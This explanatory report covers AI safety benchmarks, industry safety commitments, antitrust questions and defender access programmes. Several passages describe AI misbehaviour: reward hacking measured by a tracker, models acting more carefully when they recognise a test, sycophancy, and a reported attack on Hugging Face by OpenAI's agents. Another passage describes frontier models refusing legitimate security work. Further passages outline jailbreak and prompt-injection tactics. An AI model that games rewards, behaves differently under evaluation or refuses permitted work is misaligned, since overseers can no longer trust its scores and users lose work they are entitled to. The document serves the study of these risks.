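A model's safety score in English may be a poor measure of its safety in Hausa or Tamil. Most training data for refusals is in English, so a model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer a translation of it. The New Delhi commitment on multilingual testing addresses this problem, and some companies have tested for it. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, tested Inkling with paired harmful and harmless prompts in 17 languages before releasing it in July 2026.

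Organisations other than the frontier developers created one of the most useful shared benchmarks. In March 2026 the GSMA, the trade association for mobile network operators, and Zindi, a platform for data scientists, invited people across Africa to attack language models using their own languages. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts. The organisers kept 4,216 of these, from 307 contributors, and published them on 29 July as the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark.

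Participants used tricks such as roleplay, indirect requests and hypothetical scenarios. Harmful instructions and illegal activity were the largest categories of risk, and unsafe medical advice made up 7.7%. Native speakers are likely to notice slang, local scams and medical beliefs that a translator working from an English list would not think to include.

The prompts are unevenly divided among languages, though. Swahili has a third of them, or about 1,400, while Akan has only 3.2%, or about 135. If a model failed 10% of the prompts in each language, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 1.6 percentage points for Swahili and 5 for Akan. Dividing the Akan prompts further by type of harm would leave too few in each group to estimate a failure rate reliably.

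The organisers published test cases without results for any model. A developer that signed the New Delhi commitment could usefully run its models on the whole set and publish the failures by language. To measure how much less safe its models are outside English, it would also need English versions of the same requests. The judge would need to understand each language tested. An AI judge with weak Yoruba might misunderstand a harmful answer and accept it, making the model look safer in Yoruba than it is.

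### What a safety score can miss

A model can score higher on a safety benchmark without its developer having done anything about safety. For example, if a benchmark asks models to identify the dangerous step in a medical treatment, a model that knows more medicine will do better, even if its developer never considered the risk. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this by calculating a general capability score for each of dozens of models and comparing it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, the more capable models scored higher.

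One concern about shared safety benchmarks is that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The distinction may not matter to a customer who just wants safer medical advice, but anyone assessing a safety programme has to separate its effect from that of a more capable model. Tests of refusal seem less vulnerable to this problem. On FORTRESS, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score more than four times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the test was measuring something besides capability.

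*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader criticism that benchmarks often don't measure the qualities they are named for. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Many had vague definitions of the quality they were supposed to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers can't tell whether a 4-point lead like model A's is more than chance.

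For safety benchmarks, the definition is often the harder problem. "Harmlessness" could mean that a model refuses a request, that it refuses and suggests where to get help, or that nobody comes to harm afterwards. Most benchmarks measure something close to refusal, because it is easy to check. A model that curtly refuses to talk to a suicidal teenager might pass, while one that keeps the teenager talking and gives a helpline number might be hard to score.

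In a 13 November 2026 paper, Anthropic made a similar criticism of refusal rates. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A user can begin with innocent questions and gradually change the context until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

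Even simple persistence greatly raises an attacker's chance of success. If model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 15 times has about a 26% chance of getting through at least once. Against model B, which refuses 94%, the chance is about 60%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse a similar one. Still, a benchmark that tries each request only once can make both models look much safer than they would be against a persistent attacker.

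Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, allows for this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, the tracker measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, Nemotron's rate would mean that only about one attack in six succeeded.

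The tracker also measures reward hacking, where a model finds a loophole that earns a good score without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google had the best model on one hazard and one of the worst on another. A single safety score would hide these differences, and a company that plans to let an agent read strangers' emails needs to know specifically how well it resists prompt injection.

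Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is why Apollo Research looked for signs of such recognition in Inkling. A request for a bomb recipe with no earlier conversation or apparent reason looks much more like a test than a real user's message. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score will be too high, and adding more prompts in the same style won't correct the error. Testers could reduce the problem by using realistic conversations and tasks, but they would have to remove private information from any real ones.

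### Hidden prompts, new prompts and outside testers

Keeping prompts private is the most direct way to prevent developers from training on the test. Scale AI keeps about half of the FORTRESS prompts private, and MLCommons does the same with AILuminate. Testers can also detect such training by comparing a model's results on the public and private prompts. Suppose a model refuses 99% of 500 public harmful prompts but only 91% of 500 private ones of the same kind and difficulty. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has probably trained on the public prompts, deliberately or not.

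Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for outsiders to find badly written prompts or challenge the judge's decisions. Secrecy is also difficult to maintain with closed models, because testers usually send their prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle record them. A promise from the developer not to store or train on test prompts would help, as would replacing the hidden prompts regularly.

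New prompts also keep up with new attacks. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A set of prompts from 2024 would miss this. But when the prompts change, a lower score may mean only that the new test is harder. Testers can check this by running a few older models on the new prompts. If those models' scores also drop by 5 points, the newer model probably hasn't become less safe.

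Preferably, someone other than the developer should run the test. A developer testing its own model can choose the version of the benchmark that favors it, repeat the test until it gets a good result, or omit the parts where the model does badly, and readers might never know. Outside organizations such as Artificial Analysis, MLCommons and Gray Swan can apply the same procedure to every developer. However, they need money and access, and the companies with the most of these are often the ones they evaluate.

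Nvidia is a partner in the Safety Index and has developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Gray Swan. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. The published results give this claim some support, since they show that Nvidia's own model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection of all those in the tracker.

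## Joint testing and common rules among competitors

Outside testers can compare the safeguards that developers have already built, but each developer still decides how much to spend on them, and competition affects that decision. A company that delays a model for three months of extra testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay may do little to protect the public. Some developers have therefore made their safety commitments conditional on what their competitors do.

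### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard. The invented numbers below measure how well each company does overall, with A's result first.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A does not adopt | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies do best if both adopt, perhaps because customers then trust the whole industry more. But a company that adopts alone bears the cost and loses business to its rival.

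Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will adopt. If A adopts, its expected result is 3*p*. If it doesn't, its expected result is 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Adopting is at least as good as not adopting when 3*p* is at least 1 + *p*, which means *p* is at least one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If A thinks B has only a 40% chance of adopting, A will hold back, even though it would prefer that both adopted. Credible information about B's plans could change A's mind without any law or penalty.

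More competitors make this harder. Suppose A has five rivals that decide independently, and a single holdout would spoil the benefit. A then needs at least an even chance that all five will adopt, so it has to be about 87% sure that each one will.

Now suppose that a company without the safeguard can take most of a careful rival's customers, so that its payoff against an adopter rises from 2 to 4. Not adopting now gives A an expected 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the 3*p* it gets from adopting. Even if A is certain that B will adopt, it does better by not adopting. The same is true of B, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the companies cannot solve it by learning more about each other.

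Enforcement can solve this problem by changing the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for not adopting, such as a fine or a lost government contract, makes adoption the better choice whatever the rival does. If the enforcer catches only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be more than 4.

Companies can sometimes enforce a bargain themselves, because they release models repeatedly. Each could adopt for as long as the other does, and stop for good if the other cheats. A company that cheats then gains one extra point now but loses two points in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* is at least one third. Most businesses value next year at far more than a third of this year. But a company that expects the next model to decide the race may care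 very little about later rounds. The threat also works only if each company can see what the other did.

Developers probably face both situations, depending on the safeguard. Adding a filter that few customers notice seems closer to the stag hunt, while holding back a flagship model for six months looks more like the prisoner's dilemma.

### Conditions in the companies' policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, contains the clearest conditional commitments. Earlier versions were very different. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic "to temporarily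 pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

Anthropic (2026) replaced that approach with version 3.0 on 24 February. The latest text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists measures that the company plans to take whatever its competitors do and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry recommendations. It has instead adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. This closely resembles company A's rule of adopting only when *p* is high enough.

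The two lists differ most on the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone with basic training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendation anyway. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threat. It recommends that developers across the industry go further and argue convincingly that even a well-funded attacker could not reliably misuse or steal such a model. That would probably require security near the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND.

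Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. So it argues both that adopting alone is bad for the company, as in the game, and that it may leave everyone else worse off.

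The promises in the other three companies' policies mostly depend on the companies' own safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 safety policies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. OpenAI, for example, writes that it does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

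OpenAI's promise also has a competitor clause. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These limits stop OpenAI from simply matching the least careful company, but several developers with the same clause could still lower their standards one after another, each staying slightly above the next.

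Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, builds its framework around capability levels at which a model may be dangerous "absent mitigation measures". In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not set out steps for deciding when others had failed to do so.

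Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated". The threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so Meta's model probably would not count if another company had already released one that enables the same outcome. Developers use the same marginal-risk reasoning for open weights.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a much older conditional promise from OpenAI's charter. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would presumably decide whether a rival met that description. Anthropic's condition has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides whether it is "confident" about its competitors. It would be much easier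 to hold a company to a conditional promise if an outsider decided when the condition was met.

### The charge that Anthropic moved the goalposts

Critics objected more to Anthropic's switch to a conditional promise than to conditional promises in general. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "of course massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to act only if others did, it could have said so directly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", though he conceded that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy.

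A footnote in the second version of Anthropic's policy had already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. But this exception was much weaker than a policy organised around what competitors do, and most readers would have taken the old promise as unconditional.

Mowshowitz's broader statement goes too far, because Anthropic plans to take some definite measures regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining its present protections against weapons misuse. But it describes the goals in its new safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments" and promises only to grade its progress on them publicly.

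The criticism matters beyond Anthropic because each company in the stag hunt adopts a safeguard in the belief that the other will. If one company revises a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, its rivals have a reason to lower *p*. Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But a promise that nobody expects a company to keep doesn't raise *p* either, and Anthropic is at least open about what it will not do alone.

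The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse part of version 3.0, but it also found that the frameworks of all the leading companies "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, and some don't make clear who has the authority to stop a model. These gaps would make it hard for a competitor to tell whether a condition had been met, even if every company acted in good faith.

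### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a place to ask their rivals what they are doing. In Google's 2023 announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founders promised technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions. The Forum now lists its main tasks as identifying best practices, advancing research and facilitating information sharing. In 2025 it announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability.

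Such sharing is most useful when the recipient can act on it alone. If one company learns of a new jailbreak and tells the others, each can block it in its own models, and none has to trust the others to do the same. Information about safeguards, however, requires trust. A company that hears a rival plans to delay a model has to decide whether to believe it, and the rival may benefit from saying so even if it isn't true. The Forum's exchanges are also largely private, so customers and governments can't easily use them to check whether a conditional promise has come into force.

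### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A developer gets better evidence about the safety of a rival's models by testing them than by relying on the rival's assurances. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other so that the tests would measure the behaviour of the models themselves.

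Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and biological weapons. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini in its jailbreak tests. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models answered more questions and got more wrong.

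These results are more valuable as a second opinion than as a comparison. A company that relies on the same assumptions about possible failures when it trains and tests a model may overlook the failures those assumptions leave out. A competitor also has a motive to look hard for faults, though it may exaggerate the ones it finds, or go easy in the hope that its rival will do the same. The results don't rank the two companies, because each used tests it had developed mainly for its own models.

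Passing a test is stronger evidence that a company has adopted a safeguard when companies without the safeguard rarely pass. Suppose A starts with a 40% belief that B has adopted it, and companies with the safeguard pass A's test 90% of the time. If companies without it pass 30% of the time, a pass raises A's belief to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 67%, and A should adopt the safeguard too. If they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises A's belief to about 43%, and A should still hold back. Two companies could therefore pass each other's easy tests and announce the results jointly without either changing its decision.

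The 2025 exercise covered only models that were already public. The legal publication Lawfare suggests that fear of scrutiny from regulators may explain this. Testing after release can help a developer fix a model, but it can't inform the decision to release it.

In September 2026 *The Information* reported that the two companies had worked on a more formal arrangement. Its headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, describes the deal only as near. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that a legally binding contract would have given each company access to the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that software developers use, and barred both from keeping data from the tests. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that unreleased models were excluded.

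Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. Rai describes the talks as continuing. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* places them earlier in the year and says it is unclear whether the companies finished the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, claims that they quietly dropped it, which the other accounts do not say. The safest conclusion is that the companies negotiated but neither has confirmed signing an agreement.

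The reported terms would not have covered the most worrying systems anyway. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so Anthropic could not have tested it under this contract. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September that competitors test each other's models before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed a different idea, Amodei's proposal to have independent evaluators work permanently inside each company. This seems a more practical way to get information early, because the evaluators could see unreleased models without passing one company's secrets to another. Each company would still have to let the evaluators share enough for its rivals to rely on their findings.

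### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Without common standards, findings from evaluators inside different companies would be hard to compare. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale tests need expensive computing and staff. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

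Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They then planned to set up the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

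The Authority probably does not exist yet. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by *The Information* on 24 September, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator claimed that it had launched in October, but this was unconfirmed as of 4 December. Signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so they will probably choose those auditors before the Authority can certify any.

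The founders took FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't carry on its business, whereas an AI developer that left a voluntary authority could keep selling its models.

Common tests and trusted auditors would tell each company what the others are doing, which may be enough for them to cooperate in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the Authority would also need a penalty for cheating, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers have not been set out. Large customers or insurers might indirectly provide one by insisting on certified models. Otherwise, a company strongly tempted to cheat could accept losing its certificate.

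### Cohere's objection

Even a well-enforced standard can be unfair to companies that had no part in writing it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". His company later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so he doesn't object to every shared commitment.

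Cohere has an obvious interest in lighter rules for small developers, but the economics support part of its case. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million per model. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $200 million. The leading companies could therefore sincerely favour a costly standard as a safety measure and still gain from its effect on smaller competitors.

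A standard could avoid much of this by applying only to models above a certain level of capability. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a small company with a very dangerous model should not be exempt because its revenue is low. Someone would still have to choose the capability level, so smaller developers and outside experts would need votes in the organisation that sets it.

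### Where cooperation meets antitrust law

Common rules can also break antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on such agreements, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some of them, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

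Competitors can share technical information about threats with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this statement a useful model for AI, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A court could treat an agreement to hold back better models much like an agreement to limit output.

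Company lawyers have reason to be cautious. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less to rely on. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason the companies don't collaborate more.

In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" in an essay calling for slower development. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, and that OpenAI had already been talking with Anthropic and Google about it for several weeks. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports both views. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*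 describes the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators as a bid for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Most antitrust officials were unsympathetic to the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could shield them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in *Washington Monthly*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed its own structure for safety talks.

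These officials are convincing on ordinary safety work but less so on a joint slowdown. Mondaq advises companies to preserve independent decision-making when they collaborate. They can do that in a stag hunt, where each shares what it knows and then decides for itself. But in the prisoner's dilemma, independent decisions lead both companies to drop the safeguard, so they need a binding agreement with penalties, the kind most suspect under antitrust law. The debate was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

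The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to object. This would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs. SBS reports that paying subscribers filed a class action on 20 September over public support by Altman, Musk and others for Amodei's slowdown. Only Congress could fully protect the companies from such cases. A law requiring every frontier developer to meet the same safety standard would avoid much of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

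### The Manhattan Institute's trade

Congress could also attach conditions to antitrust relief. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market American think tank, proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for specified conduct. Developers that used it could cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft or distillation of their models. In exchange, they would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

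The Institute is mainly worried about Chinese competition. According to the Hugging Face figures it cites, Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on the platform in the year to February 2026, and American ones 36.5%. It argues that customers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. A schedule would deal with that. It would also give smaller developers something to build on, which partly answers Cohere's complaint, though it would not give them a say in the rules.

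The leading companies may not want the trade. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei considers open-weight models harder to keep safe. OpenAI supports open source within a "national framework" that it has not explained. The Institute itself concedes that the range of suitable models may be narrow, since they have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone copying the developer's best work.

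The scheme would depend mostly on the evaluation. A fixed schedule pressures evaluators to pass a model that is due for release. A developer that dislikes open weights has an incentive to submit a model that is likely to fail, because it could keep its legal protection anyway. The law would need to specify what happens after a failure, for example by requiring the developer to submit a less capable model within a few months.

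Congress has good reason to allow safety cooperation that does little harm to competition, whether or not the companies publish any weights, and making publication a condition could reduce that cooperation. If the cooperation does harm competition, open releases may lower prices for older models without making up for the loss of competition at the frontier. The condition makes most sense for the commercial part of the safe harbour, such as joint action against distillation, where the companies would gain a private benefit and the public could fairly ask for something in return.

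## Access to models and computing for defenders and researchers

A developer can help outsiders by letting selected people use its models or by paying for computers on which they run someone else's. Neither requires it to publish its weights or make a deal with its rivals. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged more than $1.1 billion to people who defend computer systems, nearly all of it in credits and services tied to their own models.

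### Four kinds of access

Companies use "access" to mean at least four different things. Credits pay for ordinary use of a model, with the same safeguards as for any customer. Vetted access gives screened users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Deeper access lets safety researchers fine-tune a model, inspect its internal calculations or test it without its filters. Cloud computing lets people rent hardware to run and modify open-weight models.

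| Kind of access | Usual applicants | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | Researchers, charities, open-source projects | Whether the project fits the programme | The same as for paying customers | Follow the usage policy |
| Vetted access | Security teams, independent security researchers | Identity, employer, type of work, account security | Closer, often with stored conversations | Test only systems they have permission to test |
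| Deeper access | Safety researchers, evaluators, government institutes | Usually case by case | Depends on the agreement | Often confidentiality |
| Cloud computing | Academics, non-profits | A research proposal | Mainly spending and security | Use the time for the approved project |

A large pledge of one kind of support can't substitute for another. A safety researcher with $1 million in credits still can't inspect the internals of a closed model, and a hospital with a hundred rented processors may have nobody who knows how to run a model on them.

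### How the companies vet defenders

Frontier models often refuse legitimate security work because it resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates. Vetted access is meant to fix this without helping criminals.

Anthropic has published the more detailed rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October 2026:

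| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids, payment networks and similar systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

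An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its registration details and confirms that it has certain security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. A red team also has to prove its competence, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

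Most users must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. They can't use the programme to serve their own customers without separate approval. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage. It can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak's two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models without the usual filters on security requests, and Daybreak Red provides models trained for security research. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September it has also required hardware security keys for individual accounts.

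The access tier greatly affects how much help defenders get with advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains or ways to bypass a login. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary access and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses. The tests didn't cover everyday work such as reviewing code, for which OpenAI recommends Blue. Defenders who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable will often need Red.

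### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic thought was too good at hacking to release. It wanted defenders to have a head start before other developers had similar models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

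Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million credit fund for open-source security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

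The donations were less than 3% of the total, but they may matter more than their size suggests, because recipients can spend them on staff, while credits buy only Anthropic's models at prices Anthropic sets. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. If serving the model cost Anthropic 40% of those prices, a figure invented here for illustration, $100 million in used credits would cost it $40 million, and unused credits would cost it nothing. Anthropic did not report in its May or August update how much of the $100 million partners had used.

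Anthropic had promised to report on the project within 90 days, and it did so after 45. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can check few of them because most of the details are still secret.

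In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a sound reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of many findings, a kind of fingerprint that will let readers confirm later that it didn't change the details, though the hash can't show that the flaw was real.

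In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Existing members moved to Specialized Access under the October rules.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has moved towards giving more defenders access. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. That month it pledged $1 billion to help defenders of essential services, such as water systems, the electric grid, local government and small banks. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the pledge covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*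 (2026) reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months.

The smallest recipients will find it hard to spend their credits by early March 2027. If 10,000 organisations shared the credits equally, each would have $100,000 to spend, and many water utilities don't have a security team to spend it. How much good the credits do may therefore depend on the training. OpenAI is working with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among American public bodies, to test a combination of access, training and hands-on help. OpenAI has not disclosed how many organisations are in the initial group.

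On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI gave access first to selected Daybreak Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest of that tier.

OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla classified as high severity. They also pointed it at the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) and CNA give OpenAI's figures for each stage:

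| Linux kernel findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws the agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Cases with a working exploit | 1,169 |
| Separate flaws after merging duplicates | 948 |
| Previously unknown among the 948 | 588 |
| Critical findings sent to maintainers with proposed patches | 304 |
| Fixed in the main kernel after ten days | 61 |
| Further patches waiting for inclusion | 43 |

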